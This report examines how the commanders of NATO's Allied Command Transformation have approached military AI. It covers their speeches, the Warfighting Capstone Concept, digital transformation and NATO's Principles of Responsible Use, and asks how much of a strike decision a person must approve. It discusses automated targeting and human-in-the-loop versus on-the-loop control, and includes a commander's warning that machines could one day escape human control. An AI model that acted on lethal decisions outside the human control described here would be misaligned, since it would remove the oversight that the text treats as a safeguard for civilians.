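# The commanders of NATO's Allied Command Transformation and their approach to military AI

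## What the command does and who has led it

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of 32 countries in North America and Europe, founded in 1949. It has two strategic commands. Allied Command Operations (ACO), based in Mons, Belgium, plans and runs the alliance's military operations. Allied Command Transformation (ACT), based in Norfolk, Virginia, prepares the alliance for future wars. ACT writes concepts, runs experiments, shapes training and advises on what equipment members will need.

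Four French officers have led ACT since 2015, a period when artificial intelligence (AI) became a practical concern for every large military. The hardest question AI raised for these commanders is how much of a military decision a person should make. Their influence on the answer depends on the powers of the post, which are narrower than its title, Supreme Allied Commander Transformation (SACT), suggests.

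### What ACT can decide

ACT grew out of Allied Command Atlantic, which had guarded the sea lanes between North America and Europe since 1952. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, NATO's leaders decided to divide their commands by function instead of geography, and ACT opened on 19 June 2003, according to Allied Command Transformation's *The Role of NATO and its Strategic Commands*. About 750 people work at the Norfolk headquarters. NATO's *Allied Command Transformation* also lists three subordinate centres: one in Norway that trains headquarters staffs, one in Poland that provides training for tactical operations, and one in Portugal that collects lessons from past operations.

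SACT answers to the Military Committee, NATO's senior military authority, which works under the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's top political body. The formal powers listed in NATO's *Supreme Allied Commander Transformation (SACT)* are mostly to propose. The commander makes recommendations, tests new concepts by experiment and supports research. ACT sponsors around 20 experiments a year. SACT's powers go further in two areas, as the commander is responsible for NATO's training and education programmes and manages the common funds for transformation.

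SACT has no forces of its own. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the present commander, told the defence committee of the French parliament in February 2025 that "NATO has no army" (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 38*, 2025). Member countries assign national troops, ships and aircraft to each mission. Vandier put the alliance's own staff at 14,000, military and civilian, and its annual budget at about €4.3 billion, compared with close to $70 billion in American defence spending in Europe, including Ukraine.

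ACT influences what countries buy mainly through the NATO Defence Planning Process, which repeats every four years and looks nineteen years ahead. The Council first approves political guidance. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), who heads ACO, then establishes what the forces need, and SACT helps turn those needs into targets for equipment and units. NATO divides the targets among the members according to the size of their economies. According to ACT's *General Lavigne's Legacy* (2024), the alliance gives guidance and recommendations, while the members have flexibility to develop their own solutions. Vandier told the French deputies that members had ended the previous cycle 30% below target.

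Technical standards have the same limit. NATO has 1,370 standardisation agreements, which set procedures and specifications so that one country's equipment works with another's. Vandier said that countries apply only 48% of them and are free not to comply. A standard for military AI would probably be applied no more widely by default. A SACT who wanted a person to approve every strike could write that into a concept and teach it in NATO's schools, but could not impose it on any member's air force.

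ACT still has real influence over design. Vandier gave the example of replacing the AWACS radar aircraft, which NATO uses to watch the skies. ACT defined an overall architecture and its standards, and members can later plug in surveillance planes, satellites, balloons or ground sensors. Whoever designs such an architecture decides much about where data goes and who sees it, long before anyone buys the equipment.

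The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), a separate body, is responsible for shared computer systems. NCIA's *Business* describes two ways of buying them: quick purchases of commercial products, and international competitive bidding for large, complex systems. The agency also handles systems design, engineering and testing. So ACT can identify a need for an AI tool and try out a prototype, while NCIA buys the finished system and ACO uses it. ACO received Maven Smart System NATO, the AI-enabled targeting and planning software that the alliance bought from the American company Palantir in 2025. ACT's *Understanding the Role of Bilateral Strategic Commands in NATO Operations* (2024) describes how the two commands coordinate through joint meetings, working groups and policy directives.

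NATO's members set its policy on AI. They decide by consensus in every committee, consulting without a vote until they reach a decision that all of them can accept. In practice, a draft often passes if no country objects before a deadline. Vandier told the Assemblée nationale that France has objected in this way several times. ACT co-chairs the Data and AI Review Board, which oversees responsible use of AI, but the principles behind the board's work came from the member governments.

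### The four commanders

American officers held the post of SACT until 2009. France had withdrawn from NATO's integrated military structure in 1966, and when it returned to full participation in 2009, the post passed to a French officer. French officers have held it since. A member country proposes a candidate, and the North Atlantic Council approves the appointment. The post has no fixed term, though every French commander before Vandier served about three years.

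General Denis Mercier took command on 30 September 2015 (NATO, 2015). He was a fighter pilot who had flown more than 180 combat missions and had been chief of staff of the French Air Force. At Norfolk he focused on innovation and new technologies. At his departure ceremony, Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's Secretary General, described big data, AI and robotics as the source of a revolution in military affairs and credited Mercier with keeping the alliance at the front of it.

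General André Lanata succeeded him on 11 September 2018. He too was a fighter pilot and a former head of the French Air Force, and had flown more than 140 combat missions, including over Chad, Iraq, Bosnia and Kosovo, according to NATO (2018). The largest project of his tenure was the NATO Warfighting Capstone Concept (NWCC), the long-term vision for developing the alliance's forces up to 2040.

General Philippe Lavigne took over on 23 September 2021. He was another fighter pilot and air force chief of staff, and had also commanded Kabul International Airport, according to Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Welcomes new Supreme Allied Commander Transformation* (2021). Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine five months later. Lavigne pushed two programmes that matter for AI. One was multi-domain operations, meaning military action coordinated across land, sea, air, space and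 cyberspace, and with non-military activity. The other was digital transformation, NATO's effort to make its data shareable and connect its systems by 2030.

Vandier has held the post since 23 September 2024 and is the only naval officer of the four. NATO's *Admiral Vandier takes command of Allied Command Transformation* (2024) traces his career from naval fighter pilot to commander of the aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle, then chief of the French Navy and vice chief of defence. He appears to still hold the post in December 2026. The latest official confirmation is from 11 to 13 November, when NATO's Deputy Secretary General, Radmila Shekerinska, visited Norfolk for talks with him (NATO, 2026). If he serves the usual three years, the next handover will be in September 2027.

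### The staff who handle AI

Commanders change every three years, so their staff provide much of the continuity on AI. Capability Development, one of the four directorates at Norfolk, leads the innovation effort and states what NATO's shared systems must be able to do.

Lanata described the first specialised teams in his foreword to *NATO-Mation* (2020), a NATO Defense College study of AI by Gilli, Gilli and colleagues. He wrote that ACT had established an Innovation Branch over the previous two years. The branch included the Innovation Hub, which works with Old Dominion University and brings outside experts together to design solutions to NATO's problems. Under Lanata, the Hub gained an Open Innovation Lab, where programmers, security specialists and the people who run the systems work together and release software in short cycles. One of the lab's early projects used AI to search publicly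 available data for information that could help intelligence staff assess risks in a target area.

Under Lanata, ACT also gathered a pool of data experts to argue inside NATO for decisions based on data. This work addresses a basic obstacle, because AI software needs data to learn from and to work on, and most military data belongs to the member countries, which are careful about sharing it. Vandier told the French deputies that every ally needs a guarantee that its data stays under control and reaches only the right users.

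A Data Science and AI team came later. In May and June 2026 the command publicised its own software in articles on AI in NATO exercises and on the command's AI in support of Ukraine. Vandier and the deputy commander, General Aurelio Colagrande, oversee all these teams.

Major General Dominique Luzeaux, digital transformation champion and special advisor to SACT, is the most visible official on data. According to Defense One's *NATO has 'changed a lot' in four years, transformation leader says* (2026), he told a conference in June 2026 that ACT supplies "the glue" when, for example, an American drone has to work with a German command system and a French sensor. He also said that NATO now prefers to adopt civilian and commercial standards unchanged, because its own took too long to implement. This is attractive for AI, since most of the technology comes from commercial companies.

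### Who decides, the person or the machine

Debates on military AI constantly use two terms that are easy to confuse. *Human in the loop* means a person must approve an action before the system takes it. For example, if a drone's software marks a vehicle as a probable missile launcher, the drone does not fire until its operator gives the order. *Human on the loop* means the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. For example, a ship's defensive gun in automatic mode fires at an incoming missile without waiting for an order, but an officer at the console can stop it.

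If the person does nothing, the drone with a human in the loop holds its fire, while the gun with a human on the loop shoots. This difference makes speed central to the argument. When a missile is seconds away, a ship that must wait for approval may not defend itself at all, but an officer who only supervises may have no time to notice a mistake.

Neither term describes the quality of the person's judgement. An officer who approves forty strikes an hour on a computer's recommendation is formally in the loop, just like one who spends an hour on a single strike.

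Both terms apply most naturally to a system that can carry out an action, and much of the AI at a headquarters cannot. *Decision support* is software that gives a commander information, forecasts or options but leaves the choice and its execution to people, who have a chance to reject a wrong answer. ACT uses AI this way in its wargames. Vandier told the Assemblée nationale that the tools produce material to help the players decide, and that the command's country specialists then judge whether it is relevant.

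An *autonomous weapon*, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once switched on. One example is a munition that circles over an area, compares the radar signals it picks up with a stored list, and dives on the first match. The person who launches it chooses the area and the type of target, but no one chooses the particular radar it attacks. ACT has no such weapons itself, but it influences them through concepts, experiments and advice to members.

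The two categories are harder to tell apart in a busy headquarters than in principle. Software that narrows a thousand possible targets to ten counts as decision support because a commander still chooses from the list. But the commander never sees the other 990, and if there is no time to check how the software ranked the targets, much of the decision has been made before the commander chooses. A promise to keep a human in the loop applies to that final choice and doesn't specify how much of the earlier work people still do.

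### What counts as evidence

Speeches, interviews and hearings show what a commander intended, or at least what he wanted a particular audience to hear. A SACT can argue in public for something no member government has accepted, and has reason to, since persuasion is much of the job.

Agreed NATO documents show what the members accepted, and they carry more authority than any speech because every government had the chance to object. The consensus rule also encourages wording loose enough for 32 countries to read in their own way, and the documents usually don't show which ideas came from the command in Norfolk.

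Tools and trials show what the command did, including which machine outputs a person had to approve. They are the hardest of the three to fake. A successful trial at ACT does not mean the system will be used in war, because ACO and the member countries decide whether to adopt it and how much autonomy to give it.

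## What the commanders said about AI and human decision

In 2018, in the last months of his command, when NATO had no AI strategy, Denis Mercier described a person's role in an AI-assisted strike in more detail than his three successors appear to have done in public. All four commanders wanted AI for much the same reason: it lets a headquarters handle more information in less time. They said much less about how that speed affects human judgement.

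### Mercier and the soldier under fire

Mercier (2018), in *SACT’s opening remarks to the NAC/MC Away Day*, gave NATO's ambassadors and senior officers a list of jobs for AI, most of them office work. ACT's analysts went through thousands of documents to forecast security trends, and AI could help them do it better and faster. Defence planners still divided military requirements among NATO's then 29 members largely by hand, and AI could fit each country's targets more closely to its plans.

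Predicting crises was the most ambitious task on the list. As an example, Mercier said Google had shown it could accurately predict a flu epidemic from data. Ten weeks later, in *How will artificial intelligence and disruptive technologies transform military operations and organizations?* (2018), he told a NATO research conference in Bordeaux that Google's flu model had ultimately failed and warned of the hubris of such algorithms.

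Mercier kept the idea of crisis prediction and found a better example for it. An aircraft manufacturer could not explain recurring trouble with an engine because it was studying only the engine. A contractor analysed data from the entire plane and traced the problem to a sensor in the tail, whose readings had stayed within the accepted margin of error. Mercier wanted software to connect equally faint signs of a developing crisis. He also recognised that, while the companies flying the aircraft had given their data to the contractor, NATO's members own most of the data the alliance would need and had agreed no general rules for sharing it.

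In the same speech, Mercier gave his main example of AI in combat, which starts with a soldier under fire calling headquarters for support. In 2018 that call went to a tactical operations centre, which ordered artillery fire or an air strike, depending on what was available. For an air strike, a controller or a drone guided the aircraft to the target. The people involved might come from several countries, and they had to weigh the risk of collateral damage and follow the rules of engagement, the orders that state when and how troops may use force. Most of the time, Mercier said, there was also a lawyer behind the screen. He considered this system proven in battle but conceptually outdated, because it sent every decision through one centre.

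In his digital version, the soldier sends the request into a network. The system locates the request, updates its picture of the battlefield and looks for nearby assets, such as other soldiers and their vehicles, sensors, aircraft, drones and perhaps a ship. These assets exchange data to process and validate the target. They offer several ways of attacking it, each with its own level of risk, taking account of the surroundings and the rules of engagement. Once the target is approved, one asset takes control of the others and proposes the best option.

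Mercier said that a human still decides at this point, "if this is our choice", but that this person need not sit in the operations centre. The rules of engagement would determine which steps ran automatically, and he did not exclude any step from automation.

The condition makes human approval optional for the alliance. Mercier's network has a human in the loop if the rules require approval, but if they automate everything, the soldier's call for help would be the last human act before the strike, and the soldier would not have chosen the weapon or, perhaps, the exact target. People would still have exercised judgement earlier, when they wrote the rules. But such rules cover types of situation, so nobody would have asked whether a family was sheltering in the building about to be hit. Mercier was also vague about who approves the target. In his account, the assets validate it, it is approved,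 and a human appears only after that.

Mercier thought the biggest change would be letting junior commanders control other units' weapons. A lieutenant near the fighting might direct another unit's drone, for example. That could satisfy any requirement for a human in the loop, but the lieutenant would have less time, fewer staff and no lawyer to consult. Mercier did see that this would require different people. He wanted leaders trained for decentralised command, and staff who could understand and explain a complex algorithm's recommendations.

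The same month, he spoke more bluntly about a coming medical experiment, in which sensors on soldiers would detect a wound and AI would then help deliver care. According to Defense One's *How NATO's Transformation Chief Is Pushing the Alliance to Keep Up*, he said this needed no man in the loop, because adding one would slow the process. The experiment was one of more than 20 AI-related trials planned for the exercise Trident Juncture.

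Speed can't be the whole reason, though. A soldier under fire needs help as urgently as a wounded one, so the same argument would remove the human from the fire-support example too. The difference is that one system treats a soldier and the other kills people. Defense One explicitly drew that distinction in its report, describing the medical system as a way to relieve people of some nonlethal decisions. But the distinction is less clear than it looks, since the wrong treatment can kill a patient.

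In a January 2018 interview with Delaporte (2018), in *The Allied Transformation Command*, Mercier said he was not convinced that every nation would accept the same level of AI, and gave this as the reason for ACT's project on autonomy. Two months later he told the ambassadors that different levels of confidence in the technology could endanger the allies' ability to operate together. In his fire-support network, for example, if one country's drone relays a target automatically but the next country's artillery needs an officer's approval, the network can work only as fast as that officer. If the artillery crew also distrusts targets that no person has checked, it may not fire at all.

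He proposed raising these questions early and perhaps writing an AI strategy, which NATO did in 2021. But at Bordeaux he said the alliance could not resolve every dilemma before starting projects and would have to learn by doing.

### Lanata on trust and ethics

General André Lanata took the same view in his December 2020 foreword to the study by Gilli and colleagues. He expected AI to improve every military function, from flagging abnormal behaviour in data to planning supply flows and steering swarms of drones. But he saw a difficulty in that commercial companies, rather than armed forces, now lead the technology. They move faster than traditional defence procurement ever has, so a tool may be obsolete before a military has finished buying it. Lanata concluded that militaries would compete mainly over how they use AI. He recommended starting with mature commercial applications to demonstrate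 value and build early momentum.

He said that trust in the machine must be informed, "not blind faith", and that decision processes must put the person in the "appropriate place" for the kind of decision. He also told political leaders that ethical reflection was essential but must not slow down research. He expected NATO to identify the ethical issues as it went along.

These positions are compatible in research. An officer can have informed trust in a system only if someone has measured its errors, which requires experiments. Users of software that picks out missile launchers in satellite images, for example, need to know how often it mistakes a fuel truck for a launcher and whether it makes more errors in snow. An ethics committee cannot determine this before the software is tested. Lanata also limited his impatience to research and development, and asked that actual decision processes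 comply with the law and with ethical principles.

Lanata wanted NATO as a whole to adopt the short release cycles of ACT's Open Innovation Lab, whose risk-assessment tool was meant to serve live operations as well as planning. With short cycles, a prototype can become a working tool through a series of small updates, and there may be no obvious day when research ends and the ethical review has to be complete. By the time the tool is in use, its developers have already settled the "appropriate place" of the person by deciding what the user sees, what the software leaves out and which actions need a click of approval.

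Lanata's two positions are therefore compatible only if someone can stop a tool from moving from experiment to use. He described no such check in his foreword, but he did support NATO headquarters' work on the ethics of military AI. NATO's members adopted their Principles of Responsible Use the following year.

### Lavigne, Badia and Wright

General Philippe Lavigne talked more about data than about AI. On 11 March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he visited NCIA in The Hague and called digital transformation imperative in an age of "Data predominance", according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Kickstarting Digital Transformation* (2022). He considered it necessary for operations across domains and for superiority in command and control. Speed depends on sharing data because software can't combine reports that sit on separate national networks. A faster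 algorithm at headquarters also can't recover the ten minutes that a frigate's radar track might take to get there.

Lavigne held to this after leaving office. In June 2025, he said in Defense One's *Move faster, share things* that the alliance needed to sense, understand and act better and faster than its adversary. He gave AI the modest role of supporting decisions. In NATO's maritime experiments, it would help combine information from unmanned systems above, on and under the sea into a common operating picture, a shared view of where everything is. He thought money as well as data held NATO back, and that even rising defence budgets would not be enough without private investment.

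His German deputy, General Chris Badia, made a larger claim for AI, telling a convention in Washington in October 2022 that it was "of highest importance" to ACT, according to DefenseScoop's *AI capabilities ‘of highest importance’ for NATO transformation efforts* (2022). He made the familiar argument about speed and understanding, and another about old equipment. The F-35 fighter already connects to a combat cloud, a network through which aircraft share data, but many allies still fly the F-16 and other older jets. Badia worried more about the older jets and hoped AI would help bring them into multi-domain operations, but he didn't explain how. Some of the difficulty surely comes from radios, data formats and security rules, which AI can't fix alone.

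Major General Tony Wright, ACT's deputy chief of staff for strategic plans and policy, came closest of any officer in these years to addressing the question of human control. He spoke in May 2023 at a conference in Lille on artificial and human intelligence in military decisions. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Senior Leadership Participates in the 5th Edition of the Vauban Sessions* (2023), he argued that AI could reduce human error because people get tired and can process only so much information. He said this raised the question of whether a human in the loop or on the loop would be more beneficial, but he did not answer it.

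This was a shift from Mercier, who had treated human approval as a choice for the alliance to make. Wright asked which arrangement works better. If people are mainly a source of mistakes, the case for making them approve everything is weaker. But people are also there to catch the machine's mistakes, and fatigue makes them worse at that too. An officer at the end of a twelve-hour shift may approve a bad recommendation when in the loop and miss the same error when on the loop. Wright's evidence supports giving officers fewer decisions and more time for each at least as well as it supports giving the machine more freedom.

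The command's summary of the speech also blurs the two terms. It describes the person in the loop as "impacting" the AI's decision process and the person on the loop as "observing and influencing" it. Neither description includes the power to withhold approval, which separates the two arrangements when the person does nothing.

### Vandier and the two kinds of speed

Admiral Pierre Vandier's main argument for AI is speed. At a conference on military AI during the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he said that analysis which once took hours or days now took seconds. *La supervivencia del más rápido*, a report by the American outlet C4ISRNET reposted by the Argentine defence university UNDEF, quotes his conclusion from Ukraine: "If you do not adapt at speed and at scale, you die." Africanews' *Military community discusses role of AI in conflicts across the world* (2025) reports that he called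 adaptation to the enemy "a question of life".

Vandier uses "speed" to mean both how fast decisions are made in battle and how fast armed forces replace their equipment and methods. These have different consequences for human control. For example, an alliance could introduce a new drone every month and still require an officer to approve every strike.

He argues that deterrence depends on showing that the allies can bring new technology into the fight as quickly as Russia can. In February 2026, he said in Defense One's *NATO innovation chief* that even the best weapons in Ukraine become obsolete almost immediately, and that Russia has also learned to adapt continuously. If Moscow concludes that NATO is lagging, he warned, it may miscalculate as it did in 2022. In NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Strengthening cooperation Ukraine*, he said that the speed of integration and adaptation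 matters more than sophistication alone.

This argument does not change the human's role in a strike, but it leaves less time for testing. Users of a targeting tool that changes every few weeks have little time to learn how it fails, and that knowledge is what Lanata meant by informed trust. Vandier has responded with training. He found that his senior officers did not know "that much" about AI and introduced a monthly package of required reading at Norfolk. He also launched Audacious Training, in which part of an exercise has no script and an opposing team forces commanders to replan, as he explained in Ukrinform's *War in Ukraine has triggered a new era for NATO* (2026).

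He has named several other obstacles. He told Table.Media's *Admiral Vandier on the military of the future* (2026) that civilian companies set the pace of innovation and military structures adapt slowly, much as Lanata had argued. Vandier also thinks Europe has no alternative to Palantir's battlefield software, according to The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir’s War AI, NATO Says*. NATO is also still moving its data. NATO Allied Command Transformation (2025) described a plan to move all of NATO's networks, including classified ones, to the cloud and then add AI tools that give commanders insights instantly.

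The speed of decisions in battle affects human control. In Paris, Vandier said that AI does not mean fewer human decisions but faster and better ones, at least in theory. The gain in speed is easy to believe, but it is much less certain that decisions will be better. Once the analysis takes seconds, the person's own thinking becomes the slowest part of the process, and a commander trying to decide faster than the enemy will want to shorten it. At the same event, Jeroen van der Vlugt, chief information officer of the Dutch defence ministry, asked whether a human in the control loop improves decisions at all when AI works through amounts of data no person could manage.

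Vandier's most concrete proposal in this area concerns air defence. He told Ukrinform in March 2026 that NATO was working towards a command system that would allocate the right weapons to the right targets. The aim is partly to limit costs, because drones arrive in such numbers that an army must shoot them down with cheap weapons and keep its expensive, accurate missiles for the most demanding threats, such as ballistic missiles. Mercier's fire-support network also matches weapons to targets, with the assets working out among themselves which should attack.

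Vandier did not say who would approve the result. There is a strong case for a human on the loop against incoming drones, since there may be hundreds of them and people die when the response is delayed. The same matching software could assign weapons to ground targets, which may have people inside and often allow more time for a decision. A commander can accept automatic fire against drones without accepting it against ground targets.

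### The silence on lethal force

Neither Lavigne nor Vandier appears to have said publicly whether a person must approve each use of lethal force. In his June 2025 interview, Lavigne argued for weapons that could strike deep inside Russia, on the principle that one can hit the archer as well as the arrow, and recommended offensive cyber operations. But the published highlights include nothing from him on how much of the targeting should be left to software. He discussed the evolving role of AI and autonomous systems in the CEPA podcast *General Philippe Lavigne on the Future of NATO* (2025).

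Vandier came closest to addressing the human role in decisions at the Paris press briefing. Asked whether machines would take control, he said he didn't know. He mentioned *WarGames* and the *Terminator* films, in which computers start or nearly start a nuclear war, and said "it could happen". He then compared AI with nuclear arms and said that one day "we will have to find ways to control the AI", or lose control of everything. The warning is serious, but it concerns AI in general and leaves the work of controlling it to the future. It gives no requirements for officers designing targeting systems today.

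Vandier later discussed topics including field experiments and the right balance between unmanned and older platforms in a September 2026 podcast, *Collective Defense in an Era of Tokens and Data Links* (Vandier and Field, 2026).

NATO Allied Command Transformation makes the plainest commitment as an institution, on an undated web page about Next Generation Targeting, a project to automate parts of targeting. It promises that human judgement will remain "the ultimate authority". According to the same page, the project will feed the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and legal thresholds into the automated targeting system, which should reduce staff workload. That is close to what Mercier imagined in 2018. "Ultimate authority" could equally mean that an officer approves every target or that an officer can halt a system that is already acting.

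The commanders may have had innocent reasons for their silence. Governments and operational commanders set the rules for approving lethal force, and a SACT may think it improper to take a public position on them. The governments also disagree, so a French admiral speaking for NATO had little to gain by taking sides. At the Paris summit, 25 countries pledged not to let autonomous weapons make life-and-death decisions completely outside human control, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. This split fits Mercier's doubt that all members would accept the same level of AI.

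Mercier's two speeches are available in full, but much of what Lavigne and Vandier said about AI reached the public through edited interviews and press reports, so the gaps may partly reflect what journalists asked. Public remarks also don't show what a commander advised in closed meetings, what classified rules of engagement allow, or how long an officer looks at a machine's recommendation before approving it.

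## What the agreed NATO documents say

In 2021, the same year as ACT's long-term concept for future warfare, NATO members agreed that a human must be responsible for what an AI system does, and that there must be a way to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. No public NATO document appears to require a person to approve each attack.

### The Warfighting Capstone Concept

ACT began work on the NATO Warfighting Capstone Concept (NWCC) in 2019, under Lanata. According to Ellison (2021) in *Mastering the Fundamentals*, the Military Committee and the North Atlantic Council agreed the text, defence ministers endorsed it, and heads of state and government affirmed it at their Brussels summit in June 2021. The full concept is not public. The version that NATO released in 2023, under Lavigne, refers to an "ambitious set of proposals" but doesn't include them.

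The concept describes the forces NATO should have by 2040 through six aims, known as "the 6 outs". They should out-think an adversary by anticipating threats and understanding the situation better, out-pace it by deciding and acting faster, and out-fight it by operating across all domains at once. They should also out-excel it through skill and initiative, out-partner it through lasting relationships with others, and out-last it in a long conflict.

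Five "warfare development imperatives" turn these aims into areas of work:

- **Cognitive superiority** means understanding the environment and potential adversaries, relative to the alliance's own abilities and goals.
- **Layered resilience** means absorbing shocks and fighting on, which depends on civilian services as well as troops.
- **Influence and power projection** means shaping events in NATO's favour and confronting adversaries with dilemmas.
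- **Cross-domain command** means helping commanders understand every domain and act quickly across them.
- **Integrated multi-domain defence** means protecting the alliance's ability to decide and act, wherever a threat comes from.

All five depend on what NATO calls critical enablers: data, technology, faster procurement, skilled people, constant preparation and close links with outside partners.

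A search of the public text finds no instance of "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "autonomous", but the text implies a role for AI. The members want "fully data-enabled" warfare, which would combine intelligence from every source and bring advanced analytics into military-strategic decisions. Much of that analysis would have to be done by machine learning because modern sensors produce so much data. The members also want to exploit emerging and disruptive technologies, a category in which NATO has included AI since 2019. A headquarters that has to outpace its adversary also has an obvious reason to automate.

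NATO armies favour mission command, in which a senior officer sets the goal and subordinates choose how to reach it. But coordinating five domains shifts decisions upwards, because only the top headquarters sees all five. Ellison, a contractor at the Norfolk headquarters, warned that this could stop local commanders from acting quickly on their own judgement. AI could worsen the problem if generals used it to direct every platoon from a screen, or ease it by giving lieutenants the general's picture of the battle, as Mercier had imagined.

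NATO addressed autonomous weapons more directly in a July 2021 article about the concept in its magazine, *NATO Review*. The article warns that these weapons will probably challenge longstanding ethical and legal norms. It proposes no limit on them, and a magazine article does not bind NATO's members.

ACT had tried out its ideas on outside experts at a symposium in The Hague in June 2020. *The NATO Warfighting Capstone Concept* (Zilincik, Vorm and Wiltenburg, 2020) reports that participants doubted that a "capstone" suited something as disorderly as war and preferred a set of flexible guiding principles. They also cautioned against emphasising technology at the expense of people, arguing that an adversary would find open debate and critical thinking much harder to copy than NATO's machines. The rapporteurs also warned about attractive but unfeasible ideas.

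The experts largely agreed with ACT about speed. They said that long political deliberation gives an adversary time to present the alliance with a fait accompli, as Russia did in Crimea. They proposed delegating more to people lower in the chain of command, who would need to use independent judgement and trust each other.

### From shared data to AI tools

Digital transformation is meant to supply the data and networks that NATO's concept of multi-domain operations relies on. Defence ministers approved an implementation strategy in June 2023, and Allied Command Transformation leads or supports 36 of its 54 lines of effort, according to the command's *Empowering NATO’s Multi-Domain Operations Through Digital Transformation* (2023).

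The purpose is multi-domain operations. For example, if an enemy missile battery threatens a port, a cyber unit might disrupt the battery's radar while aircraft attack the launchers and the port authority diverts merchant ships, all within the same hour. These actions are not new, but timing them together is difficult and requires everyone involved to have the same information at the same moment.

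The work therefore starts with data, some of which sits in old NATO systems that cannot easily exchange it. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Digital Transformation* (2025) describes the planned remedy, the Alliance Data Sharing Ecosystem, as a federation of "data lakes", large stores of information on subjects such as logistics, intelligence, space and finance. Common standards come next, so that one country's software can read another's records and check who may see them. Moving the data to private and hybrid clouds then gives users in different places access to it and the computing power to analyse it.

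AI tools depend on all of this. Software that forecasts ammunition shortages will be wrong if half the members withhold their stock figures, or if one country counts shells and another counts pallets. ACT planned the first pilot projects, on sharing classified data, for late 2025. It expects full development by 2028, and the wider target is an alliance capable of multi-domain operations by 2030. ACT says decisions that once took hours or days could then take minutes.

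The Atlantic Council's *Fusion on paper or in practice?* (2026), a study of cloud computing and intelligence in NATO, finds that the alliance's core challenge is not sensing capacity. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, describes AI adoption among European members as uneven and urges them to become able to use military AI, including advanced models, without the United States.

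In June 2026, Major General Luzeaux, the digital transformation champion, told Defense One's conference that NATO now runs short cycles of experiments alongside its long investment programmes, and tests different approaches to counter-drone defence every two or three months. He thought the members were learning quickly enough, but added that NATO still had to learn faster. His account is evidence of new working habits, but not of how much data the members share, which matters more for the 2028 target.

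The Alliance Digital Strategy, which NATO published in January 2026, extends the programme's vision to 2035 and keeps 2030 as the date for fully enabling multi-domain operations. It gives AI far more prominence than the NWCC does. The members agreed that wide use of AI in NATO's digital services "shall be promoted and accelerated". They also plan to link sensors to weapons through shared data flows, with predictive analytics and decision-support software.

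The strategy also provides for AI that runs close to the fighting, where it should "enhance operational autonomy in contested environments". NATO doesn't say whether this means the autonomy of military units or of machines. The difference matters because a platoon that loses contact with headquarters still has a person in command, while a drone that loses contact must either stop or continue without human approval.

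NATO's own bodies must strive to meet the strategy's objectives. The strategy is advisory for member countries, but becomes mandatory when they join the shared networks for NATO-led operations. This requirement is a much stronger way to influence countries than ACT's usual persuasion, because a country that wants to fight alongside the others has to connect to those networks. It could also help to enforce responsible use of AI, though the strategy's wording on this is soft. The members agreed to accelerate AI "with consideration for" their Principles of Responsible Use, whereas in 2021 they had committed to act in accordance with them. Elsewhere, the strategy also refers to "adhering to" the principles.

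The strategy's measures of success mostly concern adoption. One is how much AI and automated decision aids improve operational effectiveness. None of the published measures covers how many errors these tools make or how often people catch them, although NATO intends to define more measures.

### What the principles require of a person

NATO's defence ministers endorsed the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute pointed out that the full text is not public, but NATO's summary sets out the six Principles of Responsible Use. The principles apply to every type of AI, from office software to weapons, throughout a system's life.

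| Principle | What NATO and its members committed to |
| --- | --- |
| Lawfulness | Follow national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where they apply |
| Responsibility and accountability | Use "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility |
| Explainability and traceability | Make AI appropriately understandable and transparent, with ways to review and verify it |
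| Reliability | Define each use explicitly, and test safety, security and robustness for that use |
| Governability | Keep AI to its intended functions, with suitable interaction between people and machines, and make it possible to spot and prevent unintended effects and to disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves |
| Bias mitigation | Take active steps to minimise unintended bias in AI and its data |

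The list strongly resembles the five principles that the US Defense Department had already adopted in 2020, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024).

The person responsible for an attack must answer for it, but is not necessarily the person who approves it. A captain who sets a ship's defensive gun to automatic for the night can be clearly responsible for every shot it fires while the captain is asleep. The phrase "appropriate levels of judgment" might require more human judgment than that for a strike on a building, but NATO has not publicly defined "appropriate", so each member can interpret it for itself.

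Governability concerns the ability to intervene, and a human on the loop would normally satisfy it. Even an automatic cut-off might be enough, since the wording doesn't specify that a person must do the deactivating. Governability is harder to reconcile with a munition that nobody can recall after launch and that can't detect its own mistakes. The principle also sets no minimum time for a supervisor to notice an error and step in.

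The principle of lawfulness may require human approval in some cases, because the laws of war oblige an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take precautions. Where software can't do this reliably, a person has to. The principles also leave existing national commitments in place, so any member can insist on human approval for its own weapons.

Military practice may well be stricter than the principles. Scherrenburg writes in *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, a paper on the website of NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence, that prevailing doctrine keeps humans in the loop for most activities. In *The JAPCC AI Handbook*, Chochtoulas and Nayyar (2026) tell commanders that AI's real strength is supporting human decisions, not replacing them. Neither publication is binding on governments.

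Loose wording causes the most trouble when countries share a system. In *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, Oktenli (2026) asks whose rule applies if two allies run the same chain from sensor to weapon but set different thresholds for lethal action. Oktenli argues that NATO has largely succeeded in making the machines work together but has left this question of authority open. Oktenli proposes that each country declare its threshold in machine-readable form before a shared system enters service. Software could then hold a target until an officer from the stricter country approved it. This would make Mercier's worry about differing national rules manageable, but it would sacrifice some of the speed he wanted.

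NATO's leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy in July 2024 and left the six principles unchanged. The revision responds mainly to generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. NATO considered it vital to use this technology "as soon as possible" where applicable. The new version also contains a more detailed warning about disinformation and a plan to add measurable steps on AI to the defence planning process.

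The largest practical addition is the members' call for an alliance-wide system for evaluating AI that draws on the test centres of DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups. By March 2024 DIANA's network had 182 centres in 28 countries. These centres could measure the error rates that users need to know to decide how far to trust a system. Governments would still have to decide how many errors are acceptable before a person must check every target.

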